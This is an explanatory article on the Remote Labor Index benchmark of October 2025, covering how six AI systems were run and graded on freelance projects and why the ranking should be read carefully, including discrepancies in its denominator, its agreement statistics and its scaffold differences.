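# How six AI systems ranked in the October 2025 Remote Labor Index, from Manus to Gemini 2.5 Pro

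## What the study tested and the ranking it published

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. It consists of 240 freelance projects of the kind clients buy online, such as product animations, floor plans, browser games, logos and edited audio. A human professional has already completed each project. The AI system receives the client's instructions and files, works without help and submits its work. People then compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

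The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers, built the benchmark and published it in October 2025 with results for six AI systems. AI systems had been improving quickly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers wanted to know how much paid work the systems could now do. They found that it was very little. Their main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Manus, an AI agent from the startup Butterfly Effect, ranked first at 2.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked last at 0.8%.

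These results are from 2025 and are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The makers of all six systems have since released successors, and the best score on the benchmark is 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

### What a project consists of

Each project has a brief, a set of input files and a human deliverable. A deliverable is the set of finished files that a worker, human or AI, hands over. The researchers put every brief into the same format, with a description of the work, a list of the material provided and a list of the files the client expects back. They kept the client's own wording where they could.

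In one of the published examples, a client wants marketing animations of new earbuds. The client supplies five pictures, which show the earbuds from the back, front and top, how the replaceable battery works, and the charging case. The worker has to make 3D models of the earbuds and case, along with five short video clips that show off features such as the silicone tips, the swappable battery stem and the case. This requires inferring the products' shapes from the pictures, animating them convincingly and exporting everything in formats the client can open. GPT-5 attempted this project and failed.

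Other briefs require much more work, or much less. One requires three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for an apartment, plus lighting, electrical and flooring plans for the chosen layout, all based on an official floor plan, photographs and some extra measurements. Another, which Manus passed, requires two Halloween-themed Facebook ads that use the client's recipe pictures and three set lines of text. A pass on the ads counts as much toward the automation rate as a pass on the apartment would.

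### Where the projects came from

The researchers collected work mainly through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They recruited 358 freelancers there, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard page that Scale AI's research arm keeps for the benchmark. The researchers bought finished work from these freelancers and asked how long each job had taken and what it had cost. For rarer kinds of work, they also looked elsewhere, and either bought pieces or got the creator's permission to link to them.

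The researchers started with 550 projects and kept 240. They kept a project only if the brief and input files were enough to do the job without outside information, the professional's deliverable did what the brief asked, and all the files opened in a web-based viewer. To protect clients, they blurred faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones.

The 240 projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. Many are visual or technical, such as video and animation, 3D modelling, architecture, interior design and game development. Audio production is also included, and music composition alone makes up roughly 6% of the benchmark. The remaining categories include data analysis, market research, translation and contract law.

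The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project, but the median was 11.5 hours because a few very long jobs, the longest of them 450 hours, raise the average. Prices are similarly skewed, with a mean of $632.60, a median of $200 and a maximum of $22,500. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, and the most expensive one accounts for about 16% of that. Longer jobs generally cost more (the correlation between hours and price is 0.785 when both are on a logarithmic scale).

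These figures are somewhat uncertain because the professionals reported their own hours and prices. Where there was no client payment to go by, they estimated a fair price for redoing the work from scratch. The researchers have prices for 95% of the projects and completion times for 84%. Because some prices are missing, the published total is about $8,000 less than the roughly $151,800 that 240 projects at $632.60 each would come to. The researchers did not adjust for inflation, although most of the projects with a known date were no more than five years old.

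### Models, scaffolds and products

The six systems are not all of the same kind, which affects how to read the ranking.

A model, such as GPT-5, is the trained AI itself. It takes in text and images and produces text, but on its own it cannot open a folder, run a program or save a video. To do those things it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, files and instructions and runs it in a loop. In each round, the model writes out a step, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce the next step. The loop ends when the model marks the job as done or the time or money runs out.

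The researchers used two scaffolds. One is OpenHands, a command-line setup (CLI) in which the model types commands and writes code. The other, built by Scale AI, is a computer-use setup (CUA) in which the model also sees a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard. An integrated product needs neither, because its maker sells it with a scaffold and tools already in place.

Two of the six systems are integrated products:

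- Manus comes from Butterfly Effect, a company founded in China and now based in Singapore, which launched it by invitation on 6 March 2025. It runs on other companies' models. Its chief scientist, Peak Ji, said that the company had built it using Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, Asia Times reported. The version in the ranking is Manus 1.0.
- ChatGPT agent comes from OpenAI, which released it on 17 July 2025 as a part of ChatGPT that can carry out whole tasks "using its own computer", in the words of OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

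The other four are models, which the researchers placed in scaffolds:

- Grok 4 comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released it on 9 July 2025.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Anthropic. It was the newest of the six, with a release date of 29 September 2025 in Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, an entry in that research group's catalogue of models. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* the company called it the best model in the world for coding and for using computers.
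- GPT-5 comes from OpenAI, which released it on 7 August 2025. The researchers tested that first version.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Google. The leaderboard identifies the version as a preview labelled 06-05, that is, the one of 5 June 2025.

Each score in the ranking reflects both a model and the scaffold it ran in. The researchers ran Grok 4 inside OpenHands, with the tools and prompt they gave it, and it might have scored differently in another scaffold. They tested Manus and ChatGPT agent as their makers sold them.

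### The ranking in percentages and in projects

Each project either counts towards the automation rate or doesn't, so the published percentages can be converted back into whole numbers of projects. One project in 240 is worth 0.42 percentage points. Rounding to one decimal place shifts the published rates by at most 0.05 points, about an eighth of a project, so only one whole number fits each rate. For Grok 4, for example, 2.1% of 240 is 5.04, which means five projects.

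The table gives the ranking with these counts. A "pass" is one project that counted towards a system's automation rate. The last two columns show the passes as a percentage of 240 and of 230, to two decimals.

| Rank | System | Kind | Published automation rate | Passes | Passes ÷ 240 | Passes ÷ 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manus | Product | 2.5% | 6 | 2.50% | 2.61% |
| 2 (tie) | Grok 4 | Model | 2.1% | 5 | 2.08% | 2.17% |
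| 2 (tie) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 2.1% | 5 | 2.08% | 2.17% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Model | 1.7% | 4 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 5 | ChatGPT agent | Product | 1.3% | 3 | 1.25% | 1.30% |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model | 0.8% | 2 | 0.83% | 0.87% |

Manus produced acceptable work three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap between first and last place is four projects, and neighbouring places are one project apart. The six systems together made 1,440 attempts, one per system per project, and 25 of them passed.

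The column for 230 is there because the published documents are inconsistent. Scale Labs says the benchmark has 240 projects, 10 public and 230 private, and that only the private ones count for the leaderboard because a future model might come across the public ones in its training data. But the scores on the same page, 2.50%, 2.08%, 1.67%, 1.25% and 0.83%, fit 240 projects, not 230. With 230, no whole number of passes gives 2.50%, since five would be 2.17% and six 2.61%. Even 239 or 241 projects would put Manus at 2.51% or 2.49%. Grok 4 is missing from that page's list, but the Center for AI Safety gives its score as 2.08%, which is also five out of 240. Scores added to the leaderboard since, such as 6.25% and 8.33%, fit 240 as well.

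Most likely, evaluators graded all 240 projects, and the sentence about 230 describes a plan or a policy that nobody applied to these figures. The researchers may instead have counted passes among the private projects only and then divided by the full 240, but the number of passes would be the same in both cases. Training data is also of little concern for these six systems, since all of them were on the market before the researchers released the ten public projects. The discrepancy therefore has almost no effect on the ranking. It would matter more for a newer model, which could have been trained on those ten projects.

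### What the sample left out

The choice of projects affects the scores more than the choice of denominator. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers removed whole categories from Upwork's list, mostly for practical reasons, and kept 45. Photography can require someone to be physically present, tutoring and customer service involve talking to a client, and project management needs a team. Search-engine optimisation can't be judged on the day of delivery because its results take time to show. Desktop software won't run in a web-based viewer, and most legal work contains personal information.

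The researchers dropped content writing and related categories for a different reason. AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would show little about the differences between systems or about progress. The exclusions include business writing and sales copywriting, and the final sample has no projects from Upwork's main writing category. Some other jobs in the sample still involve writing, such as market research reports. The researchers applied this rule only to whole categories and did not remove individual projects from the remaining categories because a current model could solve them.

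This choice is defensible for a benchmark, since a task that every system passes cannot separate them, but it lowers every score in the table. The 2.5% is not the share of freelance work that AI could do in October 2025, because the researchers had removed a type of work at which AI was already good. The published results are not enough to determine how large the effect is, but an invented example shows how it works. If the researchers had added 24 writing projects and every system had passed half of them, Manus would have gone from 6 passes in 240 to 18 in 264, or 6.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2 to 14, or 5.3%. Manus's score would then have been 1.3 times Gemini's, instead of three times as in the real table.

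Some of the other exclusions probably raised the scores instead, because these systems would have struggled with jobs that involve questioning a client, working in a team or testing a live service. The researchers note that an AI could score 100% on the RLI and still do worse than people at kinds of work the benchmark leaves out.

The order of the six systems also depends on that choice. Writing ability counts only where it helps with a dashboard, a report or a translation. Neighbouring systems were one project apart, so a modest advantage on a couple of dozen writing jobs would have been enough to change the order. A client who mostly needs website copy can learn little from Manus's first place.

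## How a piece of work passed or failed

GPT-5's attempt at the earbud animations shows how the grading worked. An evaluator opened the project in the web-based viewer, which can display dozens of file types, including video, 3D models and architectural drawings. The evaluator read the brief, looked through the client's pictures, and examined the professional's clips and models to learn what an acceptable result looked like. The evaluator then compared GPT-5's files with the brief and the professional's work, graded them from 1 to 3, and wrote down the reason.

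Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, the paper that presents the benchmark, define the grades roughly as follows:

- 1: The AI's deliverable does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
- 2: The AI's deliverable satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
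- 3: The same as 2, and the AI's deliverable is better overall than the professional's.

A 2 or a 3 is a pass. The difference between them has no effect on the automation rate.

The scale has no grade for work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but that a client would still accept, perhaps at a lower price. Evaluators had to either pass or fail such work. Each system also had only one attempt, with no chance to revise. The Washington Post (2026) describes an AI-made web game from the benchmark that was playable but lacked the brewing theme the client had asked for. A client would probably ask a freelancer to revise a game like that.

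Before grading, evaluators watched instructional videos and read guidance. The researchers told them to judge as a reasonable client would, not by their own taste, and not to fail the AI's work for small flaws or unimportant omissions that the professional's work shared. The training listed faults common in AI work, such as nonsense text in pictures, objects that look different from one file to the next, and pixel images where the client wanted vector graphics, which a designer can enlarge and edit. For fewer than 20 projects, the viewer also showed a note, such as an instruction to ignore extras in the professional's work that the brief did not mention.

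The RLI evaluators knew which deliverable was the AI's. This may have made them stricter, which would lower all six scores. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, had experts compare unlabelled deliverables, although a model's writing style sometimes identified it.

### Why there was no checklist

The researchers first tried rubrics, which are lists of specific requirements for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. For example, a crudely drawn logo can have the company name, two colours and file format that a rubric requires. The researchers therefore switched to a single overall judgment, like the one reviewers make when they assess a scientific paper or a grant application.

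An overall judgment is also quicker, since an evaluator can go straight to a serious flaw without working through a rubric. But two evaluators may weigh the same flaw differently. Rubrics are more consistent, at least for requirements that can be stated precisely. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark that grades AI agents' professional work criterion by criterion, human raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time on a set of mostly factual, numerical and structural criteria. Few of the qualities that make an animation look professional could be written as criteria of that kind.

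### Votes and time limits

A majority of three independent evaluations decided whether each project passed. Sometimes two evaluations were enough, and the paper's appendix gives the number as two to three. People did all the grading because the researchers judged that automated graders could not yet do it.

The researchers asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on a deliverable but did not strictly enforce the limit. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, which is a short time to understand a brief, look through work that took a professional a median of 11.5 hours, and inspect a second version of it. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison, for tasks that took experts an average of seven hours.

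Much of the difference probably comes from how bad the AI work was. Evaluators were told to stop and fail a deliverable if they found a flaw that made it unusable. An empty folder, or an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one, takes less than 20 minutes to grade. The average therefore mostly reflects failures and is a poor guide to how long evaluators spent on work that was close to passing.

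An evaluator in a hurry could pass faulty work by mistake, because some faults take time to find. In one project, the client wanted a digital version of a hand-drawn floor plan. The best AI system produced a plan that looked plausible, but the Post's reporters compared it with the drawing and found that it was completely wrong.

### Rechecking the verdicts

Each system had between two and six passes, so one mistaken pass could change the ranking. The researchers therefore rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a pass. They do not report how many passes they overturned.

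They could not do the same for more than 1,400 failures, so two authors graded one AI deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no case in which evaluators had failed acceptable work. The researchers conclude from this, with 95% confidence, that evaluators wrongly failed at most 5.8% of deliverables.

The 5.8% follows from the size of the sample. Call the true share of wrongly failed deliverables m. The chance that a random deliverable is not one of them is 1 − m, and the chance that 50 in a row are not is (1 − m)^50. The larger m is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The limit is the value of m at which a clean sample has only a 5% chance:

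(1 − m)^50 = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

At the upper limit of 5.8%, evaluators would have misjudged about 14 of a single system's 240 projects, more than twice the six that Manus passed. A sample with no errors fits best with a true rate of zero, but 50 cases are too few to rule out errors that would matter here. If evaluators had wrongly failed 25 good deliverables across the six systems, as many as they passed, the average score should have been twice as high. A random sample of 50 would still have included none of those errors about 42% of the time. By the same formula, lowering the limit to one project in 240 would have taken about 720 rechecks with no errors.

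The 50 cases were also spread over all the systems, and about eight for each is too few to show whether evaluators were harder on one system's work than on another's. The researchers checked all the passes but few of the failures, so any remaining mistakes are more likely to have made the scores too low than too high.

Outsiders can't repeat the evaluation because the Center for AI Safety's *The RLI public set* covers the ten public projects but does not include the AI systems' deliverables or the evaluators' votes.

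### What 94.4% agreement means

The researchers revised the evaluators' instructions until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects. With the final version, evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of high reliability.

The published 94.4% agreement rate between evaluators is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it appears, because almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who failed everything without opening a file would agree 100% of the time. Two who each passed 2.9% of deliverables at random would both pass the same deliverable about 0.1% of the time (0.029 × 0.029) and both fail it 94.3% of the time (0.971 × 0.971), so they would agree 94.4% of the time without judging the work.

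The real evaluators wrote reasons for their grades, and there is no sign that they guessed. The problem is that the percentage alone can't distinguish careful grading from random grading. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, warns that raw percentages can overstate reliability when one category is much more common than the other. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

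κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Scale AI explains this correction in its own introduction to the subject, but the RLI paper has no chance-corrected figure. *MKA* reports a kappa of 0.911 for its automated grader and human raters, who agreed 96.2% of the time, compared with the 57.6% expected by chance.

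To calculate kappa for the RLI, one would need to know how often individual evaluators voted to pass, which the researchers do not report. The published numbers do narrow it down:

- If two evaluators disagree about 5.6% of deliverables, one of the two votes in each of those cases is a pass. That alone makes 2.8% of all votes passes.
- Deliverables that both evaluators pass add at most about 1.7%, since only 25 of the 1,440 attempts ended as passes.

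By a rough estimate, individual evaluators voted to pass between 2.8% and 4.5% of the time, which puts kappa between about 0 and 0.35. Even at the top of that range, a second evaluator would have agreed with a pass only about 38% of the time. These figures assume that the 94.4% agreement rate refers to pass or fail, that it comes from a typical mix of deliverables, and that the recheck overturned few passes on which both evaluators had agreed.

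A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean bad grading, because kappa tends to fall when one outcome dominates, even if evaluators agree just as often. In Scale AI's example, two reviewers agree on 70% of papers in both cases, but kappa drops from 0.405 to 0.219 when both reject more of the papers. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable with such data. It would be about 0.94 for the RLI.

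The two measures differ so much because they use different definitions of chance agreement, and neither shows how well evaluators recognised good work. Evaluators clearly agreed about most of the bad work, but the ranking depends on a handful of borderline deliverables, and there is little evidence that they agreed on those. Disagreement on 5.6% of deliverables would be about 13 projects per system, at least twice as many as any system passed.

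Raw agreement rates can be misleading. GDPval's human graders agreed only 71% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the RLI, but the best model's work in GDPval was at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of cases. With outcomes that evenly divided, two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the 71% may reflect as much real agreement as the 94.4%, or more. Mazeika and colleagues expect the RLI figure to fall as AI work improves and becomes harder to judge, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

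### What passed

Most of the projects that passed were creative, particularly ones that involved sound or images. The systems made sound effects for a retro video game, separated the vocals from the accompaniment in a recording, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also produced acceptable logos and advertisements, wrote reports, collected data from websites, and wrote code for interactive charts.

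Manus's Halloween ads are one of the published examples. Image generators are good at making playful seasonal pictures, and an evaluator can see at a glance whether the text is right and the food is there. The ads don't have to be animated or match a set of measurements.

The other published pass is a web data visualisation by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a job the system could do entirely by writing code. Mazeika and colleagues consider simple projects of this kind well within the tested systems' abilities, but note that such projects make up a small part of remote work. More elaborate visualisations could still go wrong. One client wanted a dashboard with a world map of happiness scores, linked to a second chart that would highlight the same country. The Post found AI versions with countries missing data, overlapping labels and the wrong colours in the legend.

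According to Mazeika and colleagues, the AI systems did well where the difficulty lay mainly in text or in making an image, and badly where they had to look at or operate their own work to find its mistakes. A building design, a game and a website all need that kind of checking. This explanation fits the published passes better than Scale AI's conclusion, in its announcement of the benchmark, that AI agents are good at creating things from scratch but fail at complex editing and at briefs with many precise steps. That conclusion fits only partly, because separating vocals and joining voice-overs to music are both editing jobs, and the Halloween ads had to use the client's own photos.

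### What failed

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed a project for a tree-care company. The client wanted an animated video of about 60 seconds on trimming, pruning, stump removal and tree health, in a flat graphic style with bold lettering, natural colours, moving characters and smooth transitions. The only input file was a recorded voice-over, according to a later update from the Center for AI Safety, so Gemini had to invent every scene and time it to the recording. No single picture in such a video is especially hard to make, but the characters must look the same throughout, the movements must look natural and the images must match the words.

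All the systems failed the earbuds project. According to the Post, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 built poor 3D models. Manus built none, although the client had asked for one, and its earbuds changed appearance from clip to clip. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that part of the trouble was the choice of tools. A human designer would use 3D software with a visual interface, whereas an AI system usually tries to produce the object by writing code. The grading did not distinguish between a bad model and a missing one, so GPT-5 got no credit for coming closer on that part of the job.

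The researchers analysed the written reasons given in about 400 evaluations and sorted the faults into four categories.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | Videos cut short, missing source files |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
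| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that changes between 3D views |

The shares add up to 113.7% because a deliverable can have more than one fault. In a jewellery design example from Scale AI's announcement, the client wanted a different diamond cut on an existing ring. The AI system ignored the picture of that ring and submitted images of two new ones. They looked amateurish and did not match each other.

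Scale AI says failed projects often had several kinds of fault at once. The researchers put every deliverable in the analysis in at least one fault category, however, and at most about 14% can have been in two or more. The real overlap may well be larger, because evaluators could stop at the first fatal flaw. If a video file wouldn't open, for example, they couldn't judge the animation. The 45.6% figure for poor quality may therefore be too low as well.

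The researchers combined all the systems in this analysis, so it does not explain why Manus passed more projects than Gemini. A separate count of corrupted files for each system would be especially useful. The overall rate of 17.6% would mean about 42 of the 240 projects for an average system, and a system that often saved its work in the wrong format might have moved up several places with better supporting software. GDPval does analyze the models separately, and they differed considerably. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often failed to deliver promised files.

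## How the six systems were run, and what set the two products apart

The researchers gave all six systems the same 240 briefs and input files but did not run them all in the same software. They ran Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold, and put each of the four models in a scaffold. Models that could operate a screen, mouse and keyboard went into Scale AI's computer-use setup (CUA), and the others went into OpenHands, the command-line setup (CLI).

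By that rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 belonged in the computer-use setup, and Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands. But the researchers ran GPT-5 in both setups and ranked it by the better result, which came from OpenHands. The table shows all seven runs.

| Run | Setup | Model inside | Tools for making media | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | As sold | Other companies' models, probably Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own image and video generation | 6 |
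| Grok 4 | OpenHands (CLI) | Grok 4 | Image, speech, video | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scale AI's CUA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None listed | 5 |
| GPT-5 (in the ranking) | OpenHands (CLI) | GPT-5 | Image, speech, video | 4 |
| ChatGPT agent | As sold | An OpenAI model related to o3 | Its own image generation | 3 |
| GPT-5 (left out) | Scale AI's CUA | GPT-5 | None listed | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands (CLI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Image, speech, video | 2 |

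Google also had a model that could operate a browser, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Mazeika and colleagues tried it, but it performed poorly in their setup because Google had tuned it only for browsers, so they tested the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

The three OpenHands runs are the fairest comparison of models in the study, because Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same scaffold, tools and prompt. They passed five, four and two projects respectively. In any other comparison in the table, the software or instructions differ as well as the model.

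### Tools for pictures, speech and video

Commands and code alone are not enough to make a voice-over or a photorealistic advertisement, so the researchers added three AI generators to OpenHands that a model could call: OpenAI's gpt-image-1 for making and editing pictures, OpenAI's tts-1 for turning text into speech, and a preview version of Google's Veo 3 for video. In the prompt, they firmly instructed the model to use these tools whenever a job needed them, to read the documentation first, and to wait at least 300 seconds before stopping an operation.

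The three models in OpenHands could all use the same OpenAI generator, which made them more alike than their names suggest. Grok 4 could use it to make a picture for a logo or an advertisement, just as Gemini could. Grok still had to work out what to ask for, judge the result and combine it with the rest of the job. But much of the work that passed was image and audio work, and part of its quality came from the shared generator.

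The computer-use setup was a remote machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Mazeika and colleagues list three groups of tools for it: one for the mouse, keyboard and screenshots, one for editing files, and a terminal for typing commands. Neither their list nor the prompt they print for this setup includes any media generators.

Scale Labs, however, says that all the agents had the image, speech and video tools. Mazeika and colleagues are probably right, since they describe each setup separately and print the prompts, and only the OpenHands prompt includes directions for finding the tools. They also say they added no scaffolding instructions for Manus and ChatGPT agent, which came with their own tools. Scale Labs gives only a short summary and may have applied a description of OpenHands to all the agents.

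The disagreement affects how to read two scores. If Sonnet 4.5 had no image generator, it passed as many projects as Grok 4 with fewer tools, and its published pass, a data visualisation written in code, is the kind of job one would expect it to manage. GPT-5's better result in OpenHands might also be due to the media tools rather than the command line. Neither point holds if Scale Labs is right.

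### Prompts

The researchers gave Manus, ChatGPT agent and the models in OpenHands the same basic prompt, with instructions to read the brief, make only the deliverables described in it, ask no questions, and hand over everything in one compressed folder. They also listed the file types the evaluators' viewer could open. For OpenHands, they added directions on where to find the inputs and save the finished work.

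The computer-use prompt was similar but included instructions for dealing with faults in the setup. If the model couldn't find the input folder or got a "permission denied" error when saving, it was to call one of several repair functions. The researchers presumably added these instructions because earlier runs had hit such errors. These faults could hinder a model without preventing it from finishing a job, and Manus and ChatGPT agent probably didn't face them in their own software.

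Sonnet 4.5 got further instructions that GPT-5 did not in the same setup. Following advice from early users, the researchers told it to inspect its files by taking screenshots, check its code for errors, and avoid filling the disk with notes to itself. They also gave it a way to manage more than a million tokens of context. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the context is everything available to it when it chooses its next step.

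Mazeika and colleagues thought many failures came from an inability to find and fix mistakes in visual work, which the instruction to check its work was meant to address. Sonnet 4.5 passed five projects in the computer-use setup and GPT-5 passed two. Some of that gap may come from the extra instructions, but the researchers published no run of Sonnet 4.5 without them and no computer-use run of GPT-5 with them.

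Tailoring the prompt fit the researchers' aim of measuring each system near its best. But it also means each score partly reflects how much was known about getting good work from that model, and how much of that knowledge the researchers used.

### Time and money

The computer-use setup limited each session to one hour by default. Most of the professionals took far longer, but the difference matters less than it seems because a model can write a page of code in seconds. The limit would matter most for work that takes the computer a long time, such as rendering a 3D animation, and for a model that tried to review a long video and then remake it.

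Mazeika and colleagues mention the one-hour limit only for the computer-use setup. Brand and Burnham (2026), in their review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, say it applied to the original runs in both scaffolds. There is no published limit for Manus or ChatGPT agent.

Money was much less of a constraint. A deliverable cost $2.34 to generate on average, and no attempt exceeded the $30 ceiling. At that average, one system could attempt all 240 projects for about $562, less than the professionals' average price for a single project. The systems usually stopped long before using up the budget, either because the model treated the job as finished or because the session ended.

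The researchers could have used the unspent money for second attempts or a separate round of checking. At $2.34 each, a dozen attempts at a project would have fitted under the ceiling. The study doesn't break costs down by system, so readers can't tell whether Manus came first partly by doing more work on each project.

### GPT-5 in both setups

GPT-5 is the only model with published results from two setups. It passed four projects in OpenHands and two in the computer-use setup. That difference is half the four-project gap between Manus, in first place, and Gemini, in last, but it is small enough that chance could explain it.

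Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models can't yet take full advantage of a computer-use environment. This is plausible, because working on screen takes more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. To crop a picture, for example, a model has to take a screenshot, find the right menu, click, and take another screenshot to check the result, whereas one typed command can do the same job.

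But GPT-5 had a terminal in the computer-use setup too, so it could have typed the same command there. The two runs used the same model, but they also differed in their prompts and, if Mazeika and colleagues' list is complete, in their media tools. The comparison is good evidence that a setup could matter as much as the choice of model, but it doesn't show which part of the setup was responsible.

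The choice of which GPT-5 result to publish also affected the order. The researchers' own rule would have ranked GPT-5 by its computer-use score, tying it with Gemini 2.5 Pro for last place. ChatGPT agent, with three passes, would have moved up to fourth.

Reporting the better of GPT-5's two runs gives it an advantage over models with only one published run, though it is reasonable if the aim is to find out what GPT-5 can do. Even if both setups are equally good, the better of two results will tend to be higher than a single result, because luck varies from run to run. Scale Labs says that its leaderboard reports each agent's best performance regardless of environment, but the paper has a second result only for GPT-5. It doesn't show how Sonnet 4.5 would have done in OpenHands. If Sonnet 4.5 had passed two more projects there, the same gain as GPT-5's, it would have ranked ahead of Manus.

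### What Manus was running on in June 2025

The researchers generated the vast majority of Manus's deliverables in June 2025 and the rest in September. Of the other five systems, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on the market in June. Manus therefore ranked first in October mostly on work from June, ahead of models released up to four months later.

What Butterfly Effect said about the models inside Manus changed over the year:

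- In March, the Claude and Qwen models that Peak Ji named were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several fine-tuned versions of Qwen, and his team was testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.
- In May, Anthropic launched Claude 4 and cited Manus's praise for how well the new Claude Sonnet 4 followed complex instructions, reasoned and produced attractive work. The company had evidently tried the model before the June runs.
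- In July, the day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the co-founder Tao Zhang said on stage that Manus used only models from Anthropic and Google. The source is a machine-made transcript from Data Phoenix with many small errors, but the names are clear enough.

RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang*, an undated summary of another talk, more specifically names Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. ZenML's *Building an AI Agent Platform with Cloud-Based Virtual Machines and Extended Context* (2025), a software vendor's account of a third talk, reports that Manus moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4. ZenML's account gets some dates wrong by a year, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other sources.

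The most likely combination in June is therefore a version of Claude Sonnet, perhaps Sonnet 4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These statements don't establish the exact versions, and the fine-tuned Qwen models, themselves adapted from Alibaba's work, may still have been in use.

Manus's lead can't have come from a better model of its own, and it probably didn't come from a newer model either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, run in OpenHands, came last with two passes, and it was probably also one of the models inside Manus, which came first with six. But Manus also used Claude, and nobody has published which model did which part of the work, so these scores don't show that Manus's software tripled Gemini's score.

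Butterfly Effect decided at the outset not to train its own model. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) explains that he had trained models from scratch at his previous startup, and that GPT-3 and similar models made them irrelevant overnight. This time he wanted a product that would improve whenever other companies' models did. He also wanted to ship improvements within hours, while training a model meant waiting weeks to find out whether a change had worked.

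### How Manus worked

Each Manus task ran on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre) with Linux, a file system, a terminal and a web browser. Scale AI's setup offered a broadly similar environment. The basic loop Ji describes is also the usual one. A typical Manus task took about 50 actions.

Much of Ji's post is about what goes wrong over 50 steps. Models tend to become less likely to follow an early instruction as newer material is added, so Manus wrote a to-do list into a file and rewrote it as it finished each item. This put the remaining goals at the end of the context, where the model was more likely to use them. For a brief like the earbuds project, the list could include the five clips and the 3D models, and anything not yet made would stay on it.

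The software kept failed actions and error messages in the context too. Many developers delete these before the model tries again, but Ji found that a model was less likely to repeat a mistake if the record of it was still there. To save space, the software dropped the contents of long web pages and documents but kept their addresses or file locations so the model could reopen them. It also slightly varied the wording and layout of repeated steps, because models working through a batch of similar items tended to copy what they had just done.

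The software around these steps kept changing. In March, according to The Decoder, Ji described separate agents for planning, knowledge and execution, and said users dealt only with the execution agent. ZenML describes an early version in which a planner worked out which tool to use before each action and inserted its reasoning into the main agent's context. By July, Ji's team had rebuilt the framework four times. Manus said in a late June post, *What we saw in the past three months*, that the product had become twice as fast and five times cheaper since launch.

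The leaderboard name "Manus 1.0" is therefore imprecise. The September deliverables may have come from different software, and perhaps different models, than the June ones.

Manus's media generation was changing in the same period. The company introduced text-to-video generation on 4 June, first for paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Upstart Manus Starts Text-to-Video Service to Take On OpenAI* (2025). Fla reports in *Manus adds Veo3 model for enhanced video generation*, a brief notice on a software website, that Manus also added Veo 3, the model family the researchers had supplied in OpenHands. Some of the June runs may have come before that. In its late-June post, the company said customers were already generating images and video, and it listed better image, video and audio generation among its plans.

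### What OpenAI built for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT agent's model as a separate model in the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It was not GPT-5, which came out three weeks later. GPT-5 in OpenHands beat ChatGPT agent by four passes to three, but the two systems differed in both model and scaffold, so the result can't show whether OpenAI's scaffold was any good.

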